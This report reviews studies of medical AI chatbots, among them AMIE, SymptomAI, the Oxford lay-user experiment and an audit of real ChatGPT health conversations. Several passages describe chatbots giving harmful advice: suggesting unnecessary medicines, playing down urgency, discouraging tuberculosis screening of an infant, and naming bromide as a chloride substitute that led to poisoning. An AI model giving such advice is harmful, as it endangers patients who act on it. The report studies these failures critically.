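The trial's target of 9,000 patients was thus adequate for the top row and far too small for the others. Its estimate of the effect is close to the middle row. The bottom row uses roughly the rate that Agweyu and colleagues observed, with 17 patients in hospital or dead without AI and 14 with it. A reduction of a quarter would lower 17 to about 13, but a count of 17 typically varies by about 4 through chance alone, so a real benefit of that size could not be distinguished from chance.

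The trial's sponsor hired two academics to study an extension. They found that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial. Time is as much of an obstacle as money. The trial enrolled about 9,700 patients in 12 weeks, and at that pace enrolling 183,000 would take over four years. By then, nobody would be using the model tested.

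Researchers could recruit sicker patients instead. If 10% of a group would otherwise get worse, about 6,700 patients would be enough to detect a one-quarter reduction in that rate. Such a trial is feasible, but it would not show whether the tool helps ordinary patients with a cough, who usually recover whatever the officer does.

### Chatbots that prepare patients for a doctor

In two Chinese trials, patients rather than clinicians used the chatbot. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested PreA, which runs on a small OpenAI model, at two hospitals in western China, where many patients go straight to a specialist without a referral. PreA asked patients about their symptoms and history for about three and a half minutes, then wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests, which the specialist read before the visit.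 The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use PreA on their own, use it with a staff member's help, or see the specialist as usual.

Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes after PreA alone and 4.41 minutes without it. Specialists spent 15 seconds reading the PreA report, compared with 4 seconds on the bare report in the usual-care group, so they saved about a minute per patient overall. The average patient's total time rose to about six and a half minutes. Patients with PreA rated communication as easier (3.99 against 3.44 out of 5), though they knew which group they were in. Staff help made no difference, which suggests that patients could use the chatbot by themselves.

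Specialists rated the reports far more useful for coordinating care than the usual-care reports, at 3.69 against 1.73. The usual-care reports were a very weak comparison because they gave only the patient's age and sex. Doctors in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar doctors outside it, but they were not randomly assigned, and those who joined may already have been faster.

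Saving a minute per patient is valuable in a hospital with long queues, but Tao and colleagues did not measure whether diagnoses were right or whether patients recovered. They found no systematic difference between the notes that specialists wrote with and without PreA. This suggests, reassuringly, that the specialists were not just copying the chatbot, but also that they made much the same decisions as before, so any health benefit would probably have to come from seeing more patients.

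Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, tested a chatbot called P&P Care with 2,113 people, most of them rural, in 11 Chinese provinces. It ran on GPT-4o mini, asked about symptoms and suggested diagnoses, tests and preventive steps. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, and half could also watch short videos beforehand on how to start a conversation, manage the time and end it. The trial therefore measured the effect of the videos and did not compare the chatbot with a doctor or with no care. The researchers had wanted a group with ordinary care, but doctors were scarce and reluctant to be recorded.

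The main outcome was how well people understood their own health needs. Evaluators scored this from the conversations without knowing who had been offered the videos, and the average was 2.95 with the videos and 2.34 without. People in the video group also wrote or spoke more, which gave the evaluators more material in which to find evidence of understanding. People's ratings of their own understanding hardly differed between the two groups (3.79 with the videos and 3.72 without).

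Li and colleagues compared the chatbot with doctors, but outside the randomized part of the trial. They collected 110 recorded clinic consultations, and evaluators scored the chatbot higher on diagnosis, at 4.13 against 2.86 for the doctors. The chatbot and the doctors had different patients with different complaints, and the evaluators were again judging text. In 39% of the clinic consultations the doctor also examined the patient, for example by listening to the chest or taking blood pressure, which P&P Care cannot do.

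## Can AI interview and diagnose patients itself?

An AI can interview a patient by text and usually include the right diagnosis in its list of possibilities. Nobody knows whether this is safe without a doctor, because a physician watched every conversation in the best study so far, which tested AMIE, Google's experimental system for medical conversations. In two larger Google studies of people using health apps, chatbots did better when they led the conversation than when patients had to volunteer the facts. Neither study measured whether anyone's health improved.

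### How AMIE runs an interview

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is an LLM with detailed instructions for running a consultation. The version tested with real patients first used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model with no extra medical training. After 50 chats the replies had become slow, so the researchers switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study's results combine chats with both models.

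The instructions divide the conversation into five phases. During intake, AMIE greets the patient and asks for basic details and the main complaint. It then takes a history, choosing each question based on the answers so far. Next, it asks questions to distinguish between its leading explanations, and reads back a summary so that the patient can correct it. After that, it presents its assessment as possible diagnoses and next steps to discuss with a doctor. In the wrap-up, it checks that the patient has understood, answers further questions and sometimes revises the assessment.

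Throughout the chat, AMIE updates a record that the patient doesn't see, with a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses, the facts still missing and a draft plan. Suppose a 52-year-old man types that he has had heartburn for three weeks. The record might list acid reflux first and heart disease lower down, with a note that AMIE hasn't yet asked whether the pain comes on when he climbs stairs. AMIE would ask that next, because the answer could move heart disease to the top. LLMs tend to answer even when key facts are missing, and a written list of gaps prompts the model to ask another question first.

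Google first tested AMIE in text chats with simulated patients, and it did at least as well as primary care doctors, according to Google Research's *AMIE*. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026) then tested it with simulated patients over several visits. AMIE's plans were non-inferior to the doctors', and the doctors did not do better in any area. But the early comparisons made doctors type to their patients, which few normally do, and the simulated patients followed scripts.

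### The Boston clinic study

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AMIE at a large Boston primary care practice between April and November 2025. Patients with a new, non-emergency complaint could chat with the AI up to five days before their appointment, while a physician watched live through a shared screen. The physician had to stop the chat if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, if the AI seriously distressed the patient, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked. Afterwards the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. The doctor at the appointment received a summary and the transcript, which included AMIE's suggested diagnoses. AMIE also wrote a plan for tests and treatment, which only the researchers saw.

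The supervisors never had to stop any of the 98 chats. But even if 3% of chats needed stopping, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing 98 in a row that didn't. Frequent serious problems are therefore unlikely, but the study was too small to tell us much about rare ones.

The preprint, posted in March 2026, includes 100 patients who finished the chat. The version that *The Lancet* published in October includes only the 98 who also attended their appointment. Of the other two, one had recovered, and one was outside Massachusetts on the day of a video visit, so state law did not allow the visit. The 98 is the better number because the researchers could compare AMIE with a doctor only for those patients. The main accuracy figures did not change because the preprint's were already based on those 98 patients.

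The count of smaller problems did change between the preprint and the journal version. The preprint mentions three times when a supervisor commented, twice to clarify possible emergencies and once to correct AMIE for describing a past operation as a future one. The journal version reports one made-up statement and five chats in which a supervisor added clinical information, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the total at up to six chats. So a physician corrected or added something in roughly one chat in sixteen.

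The 98 patients were a selected group from a practice that scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care. Participants needed English as their main language, an online account with the practice and a laptop or desktop computer, because the supervision did not work on a phone. The study excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. Over half of all the urgent visits were by people over 60, while 51% of the participants were under 50.

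Even this screening missed two people who should have been excluded. Their records listed other reasons for their visits, but in the chat one wanted help with something related to pregnancy and the other with a mental health problem, so the researchers withdrew them. A chatbot open to the public would often encounter such patients.

Eight weeks after each appointment, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's record and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's first seven suggestions included that diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). It was in the top three for 73 patients (75%) and first for 55 (56%). *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (Yesil, 2026) also gives the 90% figure for the journal version.

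These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy. No test confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the patients, so their records mostly held a doctor's opinion, and that doctor may have read AMIE's list before the visit. If the list influenced the doctor's diagnosis, the study would count AMIE as correct for matching its own suggestion. AMIE scored somewhat higher on these patients than on the 46 whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and illnesses that need no test may be easier to recognize.

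Physicians rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans against those of the doctors at the appointments, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

The doctors had big advantages, since they could examine the patient, open the medical record and read AMIE's transcript. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, add that the doctors knew their clinic. This is probably why the doctors did better on practicality in this study but not in the simulations. AMIE's diagnostic result is impressive for a system that had only a text chat, but 98 patients are too few to show that it was as good as the doctors.

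The raters could also partly tell the AI's answers from the doctors', even though the researchers reformatted the plans and cut each pair of diagnosis lists to the length of the shorter one, usually the doctor's. The raters offered a guess about the source in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right.

A more worrying result for unsupervised use is that AMIE became more confident as a chat went on, whether or not it was right, and its confidence did not predict its accuracy. A service that sent patients to a doctor only when the AI was unsure would therefore miss many of the AI's mistakes.

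**What the doctors thought.** Doctors returned surveys for 60 visits, but in 16 of them they had not had a chance to read the transcript. In the other 44, they found it helpful in 33 and thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did in 25. One doctor rated a chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer, which made the patient anxious. Doctors said in interviews that they spent less of the visit collecting facts and more of it checking them. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* reports a similar view among specialists in the Chinese PreA trial, where 56 of the 72 who found that chatbot useful listed history taking among its most valuable features.

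Unlike the PreA trial, the Boston study had no comparison group. The title of Schaekermann's (2026) announcement of the results, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, goes further than the evidence on those relationships, which consists of interviews and surveys. Google's parent company paid for the study, and Adam Rodman, one of its senior authors, was a visiting researcher at Google for part of it. The *Lancet* paper itself is careful, and concludes that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

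### SymptomAI: who should lead the conversation?

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) offered a symptom-checking chatbot to Fitbit users in the United States from June 2025 to April 2026. No clinician took part in the chats, and 13,917 people completed at least one. This is much closer to how people use chatbots at home, although participants knew it was research, not medical care. The chatbot ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model than either of those behind AMIE. The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions that differed only in their instructions.

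| Version | How the conversation ran | Right diagnosis among the first five |
|---|---|---|
| User-led | The user decided what to mention | About 59% or 47% (explained below) |
| Fixed questions | Standard medical questions, in at most six turns | 77.5% for the two question-based versions together |
| Flexible questions | The same topics, but the chatbot could reword or skip questions | (as above) |
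| Free choice, list every turn | The chatbot chose its questions and updated its list each time | 72.1% for the two free-choice versions together |
| Free choice, list at the end | The chatbot chose its questions and gave one final list | (as above) |

Breda and colleagues report that the four versions that questioned the user were on average 27.57% more accurate than the user-led version. This could be a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. The four versions averaged about 75%, so the user-led version scored about 59% if the gain is relative and about 47% if it is in percentage points. The gain is large either way, and each of the four versions was more accurate than the user-led one.

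The difference between set questions and free choice was small enough to be due to chance. The benefit therefore seems to come from getting more information from the user, and a checklist that any medical student learns is enough for that. Someone who types "my stomach hurts" may not mention that the pain began near the navel and moved to the lower right, a classic sign of appendicitis, unless the chatbot asks where it started. The result also fits an Oxford experiment in which lay users who steered the conversation did far worse than the model did alone.

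The researchers could score accuracy only for the 1,228 of 13,917 people who reported a clinician's diagnosis. People decided whether to report after they were randomly assigned to a version of the chatbot. If people were more likely to report when the chatbot had guessed right, and this tendency was stronger for some versions than others, the comparison between versions would be biased. Reporters and non-reporters had similar ages, sexes and types of illness, which is reassuring but doesn't show whether this bias occurred.

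### Did the AI beat the physicians?

Breda and colleagues also compared the chatbot with family physicians on 517 of these conversations. Two physicians read each transcript and wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses. Another physician then ranked the three lists without knowing who had written them, and put the AI's first more than half the time, compared with a third expected by chance. The odds ratio for top-5 accuracy was 2.56 in the AI's favor. Because the lists came from the same conversations, this means that when only one of two lists, the AI's or a physician's, contained the diagnosis, it was the AI's about 72% of the time.

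The AI made better use of the transcripts than the physicians did, and this was a fair test of that skill. It was a much less fair test of diagnosing patients, because the physicians had to work from an interview that the AI had conducted and could not ask a question, look at a rash or press on a stomach. When they felt confident about their own lists, they did about as well as the AI, whose lead came from the conversations where they were neutral or unsure. An unsure doctor would normally ask more questions or examine the patient. In Boston, where the doctors could do both, AMIE's diagnoses were rated about level with theirs. The transcript comparison also used only three physicians, so its result depends heavily on how good those three were.

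Another weakness is that the reference diagnoses are patients' own accounts of what a clinician told them, and some will be garbled or out of date. Some patients had already seen a clinician before the chat, and someone who knows they have gallstones may describe their pain in a way that reveals the diagnosis. Top-5 scoring is also generous when most complaints are common, since a list of five everyday illnesses will often include the right one. It doesn't measure whether the AI can tell which of the five is dangerous.

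The study had one check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. In the days before 1,546 people reported symptoms that the chatbot attributed to a respiratory infection, their Fitbits recorded the changes in heart rate and sleep expected in someone falling ill. This shows that the users really were ill, but not that the chatbot picked the right illness, since several illnesses would raise the heart rate.

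The finding about who leads the conversation will probably hold for later models, though the gap will shrink if ordinary chatbots start asking more questions by default. Breda and colleagues say that, as of May 2026, none of the major consumer chatbots insisted on asking more questions before offering a diagnosis.

### Preparing patients for a visit

A chatbot can also question patients without diagnosing them. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson et al., October 2026) reports a trial of such chatbots in the Google Health app. The trial randomly assigned 5,960 US adults to a chatbot with minimal instructions or to one of two versions of a "visit preparation agent". All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent asked about the coming appointment, explained what was likely to happen, answered health questions, suggested topics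 to raise and wrote a summary.

Right after the chat, 73.8% of people who used the agent felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain chatbot, and 81.4% felt they knew what to ask, compared with 67.1%. Primary care doctors who read a sample of completed chats rated the agent's help comprehensive in 67.2% of its chats, compared with 50.6% for the plain chatbot. They rated the safety of at least one part of the chat as less than clearly positive in 12 of 189 chats with the agent and 3 of 83 with the plain chatbot, a difference that could be due to chance.

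The trial began with 5,960 people, but its analysis included only 802. Most participants never started a chat, and the researchers dropped many chats that were empty or unrelated to health. They kept 46% of the chats with the agent and 37% of those with the plain chatbot, so the two groups were no longer strictly random. For example, people using the agent were more often preparing to see a specialist. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the gains in feeling prepared and in knowing what to ask remained, but the gain in confidence about making the most of the visit was no longer statistically significant.

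Little is known about whether the visits went better. Only 59 of the people who replied two weeks later had seen a clinician in the meantime. The visit had matched expectations for 36 of the 46 who had used the agent and 9 of the 13 who had used the plain chatbot, but these numbers are far too small to compare the two reliably. Everyone in the trial prepared with AI, so it can't show that a chatbot is better than writing three questions on paper.

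The trial's most useful finding for later research may be that patients' and doctors' ratings of the same chats were not significantly correlated. Doctors did not reliably think well of the chats that left patients feeling well prepared. Satisfaction surveys, which are the easiest data for a company to collect, are therefore poor evidence that a medical chatbot gives good advice.

### What a trial of unsupervised diagnosis would have to measure

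The most important outcome would be serious illness that the AI missed. Such misses are rare in primary care, so the trial would have to be large. Suppose doctors miss something serious in 0.5% of visits, and the health service would tolerate no more than 0.75% from an AI. The formula used earlier for the Kenyan trial then gives about 12,500 patients in each group, or 25,000 in all. The Boston practice took more than half a year to recruit 100, so recruiting 25,000 in the same time would take about 250 such practices.

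The trial would have to count missed illness and also needless tests, referrals and emergency visits, along with their cost, because an AI that sent everyone to hospital would miss almost nothing. AMIE's plans were weakest on cost and practicality, so an unsupervised system might do worst on these measures.

The patients would have to include people the Boston study left out, above all those having an emergency. No one in that study needed emergency care, so it doesn't show whether AMIE would recognize a heart attack in a real patient who described it badly. The comparison group should get whatever care people would otherwise have had. In Boston that means an appointment within days, but in many places it means a long wait or nothing. An AI that is worse than a prompt appointment could still be better than no care.

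The researchers would also need to find out what was really wrong with every patient, including those the AI had reassured. The doctors who settled the diagnosis should not see the AI's list first, or the trial would repeat the Boston study's problem. After the AI has given its advice, the researchers could have a doctor who knows nothing about that advice see the patient within a day or two. Comparing the AI's conclusions with the doctor's would show how often the AI alone would have been wrong, and few patients would come to harm in the meantime. This design would not show what patients do with the advice when they have no appointment to go to.

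## What happens when people consult a chatbot alone?

People who consult a chatbot alone often don't get the right answer, even when the chatbot could have given it. In the best experiment so far, LLMs named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when researchers typed in the whole case. Ordinary people using the same models named one about a third of the time, and people who mostly searched the web did better. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones ask more questions. An audit of real conversations, some from 2026, still found a good deal of risky advice, but nobody knows how many people it harms.

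### Who asks, and when

When KFF (2026), a US health policy research organization, polled 1,343 adults in February and March, 32% said they had used an AI chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. About 29% had asked about physical health and 16% about mental health. Far more had asked a health professional (80%) or used a search engine (68%). In a later poll, KFF found that 29% of adults use chatbots for health advice at least once a month.

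Most users (65%) said a major reason for asking a chatbot was to get quick advice. Some had few alternatives, since 19% said they could not afford to see a provider and 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Cost was a reason for 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000, and the lack of a provider or appointment for 38% of users under 30. Of the people who asked about physical health, 58% later saw a doctor or other provider. Roughly one in eight adults overall asked and did not see one, though many of them probably did not need to.

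*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analyzed over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026, about a fifth of them from the United States. General questions, such as how a drug works, made up 40%. Nearly one in five were about a personal symptom, test result or condition. One in seven of those personal questions concerned someone else, such as a child or an aging parent. A person asking for someone else may not know exactly where it hurts if the chatbot asks.

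OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten US health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, which OpenAI defines as 8am to 5pm. Weekday clinic hours cover only 45 of the 168 hours in a week, so if conversations were spread evenly around the clock, 73% would fall outside them (or 63% if OpenAI counts weekends as clinic days). The figure shows that the doctor's office is usually closed when people ask, but not that they save their questions for the night.

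The Copilot data are better evidence that questions change in the evening and at night. Microsoft AI's *Health Check* reports that emotional wellbeing rose from 3.4% of health questions during the day to 4.3% in the evening and 5.2% at night, and that questions about symptoms also rose at night. Part of the rise occurs because people ask less about coursework and paperwork in the evening, which increases the share of all other topics.

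Some night-time users may be especially vulnerable. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), participants with more symptoms of depression had 14.2% of their conversations between 11pm and 5am, a larger share than other participants. ChatGPT was not reliably more likely to point them towards professional help. The data can't show why they used it at those hours.

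### The Oxford experiment

The main evidence on how people fare with a chatbot's help is a randomized study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios to handle as if they had fallen ill at home.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this last group, the control group, used a search engine or went straight to a website they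 trusted, usually the NHS site.

Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group. Participants chose a level of care and named every condition they thought relevant. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
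|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's replies in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), or about 47% compared with roughly a third in the chatbot groups. It also named dangerous "red flag" conditions more often. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing where to seek care. About 43% of all answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five options, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, and were much better at naming illnesses than at judging what to do about them.

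Nobody tested why people who searched did better than people who used a chatbot. One possible reason is that a page on the NHS site describes an illness in enough detail for readers to check it against their own symptoms, while a chatbot's short list gives them less to check.

### Where the right answer got lost

In 100 typical cases, the model alone would name a relevant condition in 95. In conversation with a user, it would mention one in about 69, and at most 34 or 35 users would include one in their final answer. So in about 26 cases the model would not mention a relevant condition that it could name alone, and in at least 34 more the user would leave out one that the model had mentioned.

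The first loss occurred partly because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read a random sample of 30 conversations and found that 16 opened with only part of the relevant information. Users mentioned more symptoms later in 7 of those conversations but not in the other 9. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes one person who reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but not where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, but the right answer was gallstones.

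People can't easily avoid leaving out important information, even when they know they might. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), 6 of 15 participants worried about forgetting to mention something important. Some tried to recall the questions doctors usually ask and used them as a checklist. This is sensible, but it depends on having seen enough doctors to know the questions.

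The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model first gave the right answer, then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that didn't matter to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model advised a participant in Britain to call an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, Australia's emergency number.

The second loss, between the chatbot's reply and the user's answer, was larger. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions. Some users trusted the chatbot's tone, and one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

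Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with LLMs instructed to act as patients. These artificial patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, nearly twice as often as the humans, so a company that tests its chatbot only on artificial patients is likely to overrate it. The artificial patients' results on a given scenario also did not predict how real people would do on it. Exam scores were no better at predicting people's results. In several cases a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

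### One headache, two answers

Two participants using GPT-4o were given the same scenario, a young man with bleeding around the brain. One described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down, and eye pain from the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark, quiet room and painkillers. The other wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", had a stiff neck and could not stand the light, and asked what to do. GPT-4o directed that person to the emergency room.

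Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* quotes Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, as saying that nobody knows why such small changes matter so much. This is probably partly because only the second message mentioned a sudden onset, the typical sign of this kind of bleed. That message also asked what to do, which may have prompted a more decisive answer.

But the first reply was still bad. A stiff neck with pain from light can be a sign of meningitis, which is also an emergency. The model could have learned the fact it lacked by asking whether the headache had come on suddenly, an obvious question that the scenario answered. The Fitbit study found the same weakness in a chatbot that let the user lead the conversation.

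### Would a newer chatbot do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and companies have since replaced the models. According to The Star, OpenAI provided data showing that ChatGPT now asks follow-up questions about six times as often as the version in the study did. That should reduce the first loss, but it is less clear that it would reduce the second, because those users had already received a relevant suggestion and did not use it. Better models might help by suggesting fewer wrong conditions alongside the right one, or by explaining why one possibility matters most.

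Newer models still don't ask for more information as often as they should. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on written patient messages, some of which gave too little information to choose a level of care. The right response to those messages was to ask for more, but even with an added instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented, the models did so only 33.5% of the time.

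This figure probably makes the models look worse than they are. When a user typed only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", GPT-5.5 told them to sit or lie down, listed about a dozen signs that would justify calling 911, and then asked four useful questions. Many doctors would be fairly happy with that reply. Hua and colleagues allow only one action per reply, so a reply that both warns and asks can count as a failure to ask. They have a point about the order, though, since a dizzy person may not read as far as the questions. The figure also calls for caution because GPT-5.5 helped write the test cases and classified all the replies.

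Another objection is that nobody in the Oxford study was ill. Ethan Goh, who led the 2024 trial of GPT-4 with doctors, told The New York Times that people might talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Real patients could do better or worse than the participants did. Someone in real pain can press on their stomach and report what happens, and has a strong reason to keep asking. But they may also be frightened, and they don't have a tidy description of their symptoms to copy from, as the participants did.

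Participants earned only £2.25 each, so low effort could explain some of the gap between the models alone and people using them. It probably doesn't explain why the control group did better, because its members received the same pay. But the comparison with the control group depends on Britain having a free and reliable public health website, and chatbots might look better in a country without one.

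A Chinese trial could show whether the result holds elsewhere. Huazhong University of Science and Technology randomly assigned lay people to use a chatbot or a search engine to work out what was wrong and where to seek care. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists the trial as completed, and Syfrah identifies the chatbot as DeepSeek. The trial again uses written cases, so it will not resolve Goh's objection.

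### An audit of 15,555 real conversations

For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) studied real conversations rather than invented patients. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their full chat histories, from December 2022 to February 2026, and found 15,555 conversations about health. A Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, then rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7. The researchers gave each conversation the score of its worst reply and counted 3 or below as high-risk.

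Most conversations were fine, with a median score of 6, but 20.6% to 26.3% were high-risk, depending on the country, and more than half of the users had at least one high-risk conversation. Among conversations about a symptom or an existing condition, 33% to 48% were high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those seeking general information.

Scoring a conversation by its worst reply makes high-risk advice look more common than scoring each reply separately would. If each reply independently had a 5% chance of being high-risk, a conversation with five replies would have a 23% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.95^5). A rate of one in five conversations is therefore compatible with about one high-risk reply in twenty.

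The same effect makes it harder to interpret the paper's most surprising result, that the high-risk rate rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may hold longer conversations, which have more chances to go wrong. GPT-5.2, the newest model, did better in India and Nigeria, but the numbers were small. The finding is a good reason to doubt that new models are automatically safer with real users, but it is weak evidence that they are more dangerous.

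One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations to see what had gone wrong. In 61, the advice was wrong or harmful, or lacked a necessary warning. In 56, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to a professional or played down how serious the problem was. It advised one parent against screening an infant who had been exposed to tuberculosis. The researcher found a concrete fault in every conversation that Gemini had flagged. This is a limited check, because a reader who expects a fault will usually find one, and because no clinician scored the replies.

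The researchers also had Gemini score 5,657 of the conversations again with a summary of what the user had revealed in earlier chats. About a quarter of those it had first rated low-risk became high-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed most, since fasting or heavy lifting may suit a healthy adult but injure someone with an ulcer or a recent operation. ChatGPT may not have had access to the earlier chats when it replied, so a higher rating doesn't always mean that it ignored information it had, though a doctor with the patient's file would have had that information.

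An older test of drug advice had worse results. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a 2024 study in which researchers posed as patients with diseases common in poorer countries. ChatGPT suggested unnecessary or harmful medicines in 23 of 27 trials, including 16 in which its diagnosis was correct.

### Documented harm

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-known case of harm. A 60-year-old American who wanted to remove chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT, then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide he bought online and used it for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him, and then began to hallucinate. He had bromide poisoning, which is now rare but was fairly common a century ago, when many sedatives contained bromide. He recovered in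 hospital.

His doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, so he may have taken a reasonable answer to a chemistry question as dietary advice.

A case like this proves that such harm can happen, but published cases can't show how often it does. Doctors mostly write up unusual cases, so someone who stayed home too long with pneumonia because a chatbot reassured them would rarely appear in a journal. OpenAI says more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health every day. If the answers seriously harmed one in a million of each day's users, that would be more than 14,000 people a year, and journals might still publish only a handful of reports. It is also hard to know what would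 have happened without the chatbot, since the man with bromide poisoning might have found the same idea through a search engine.

ECRI, a nonprofit that works on patient safety, named the use of AI chatbots in medicine the most significant health technology hazard of 2026, Science News reports, but the ranking is not a count of injuries. Surveys at least cover a known group of users. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese's report on a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025, found that 11% of recent users had received AI health advice they believed was unsafe. The figure misses people who followed bad advice without recognizing it and includes people who were wrong to worry. Asking every patient at a set of emergency departments whether they had consulted a chatbot, and what it told them, would give a better estimate of harm.

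### What advice at any hour is worth

OpenAI supports its case for round-the-clock advice with success stories. In one, a San Francisco woman asked ChatGPT about her mother in Indonesia, who had suddenly lost vision in one eye. The family had blamed tiredness. ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. A blood pressure reading supported the warning, and the mother went to hospital and recovered most of her sight. The advice may well have saved her vision, but such stories have the same weakness as case reports of harm, and OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, chose these ones.

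Users report benefits. In the Gallup survey, 46% said AI had made them more confident when talking to a provider, 22% said it had helped them identify a problem earlier, and 19% said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. The claim about tests is much less credible than the one about confidence, because people know whether they feel confident but usually can't tell which tests were unnecessary. KFF found that 92% of people who had asked about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, but in the Google trial of visit-preparation chatbots, patients' ratings of a chat had no clear relation to doctors' ratings of it.

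Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, followed 25 patients who kept diaries of their chatbot use for four weeks. The patients used chatbots to understand medical jargon, prepare what to say to doctors and weigh decisions, and for company between appointments. Much of this carries less risk than asking for a diagnosis, and a doctor can still correct a misunderstanding at the next visit. But the study is small, and the researchers had told participants that the tools were no replacement for medical care.

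Nobody has measured whether people who ask a chatbot at night end up healthier than those who don't. The natural comparison is with other sources available at that hour, such as search engines. The Oxford control group mostly used search engines and health websites, and did at least as well as the chatbot users. A chatbot therefore has to offer something besides constant availability, such as asking the right questions or explaining an answer in the user's own language.

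In the Gallup survey, 14% of recent users said AI advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese project this to 14 million adults. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that a quarter of adults have used AI for health, since 14% of that group would be about 9 million. On either figure, millions of people skipped a visit. If most of them had a cold, the advice saved them time and money. A few may have needed treatment, but the survey did not follow up to find out.

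## How often do chatbots misjudge urgency?

Chatbots tell some people in danger to wait a day or two, and they unnecessarily send many more people with minor complaints to a doctor. The measured error rates depend heavily on the test. In two studies from 2026, chatbots underestimated the urgency of 5.5% of emergencies in one and 52% in the other. The widely reported 52% figure covers only two illnesses.

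### The Mount Sinai test

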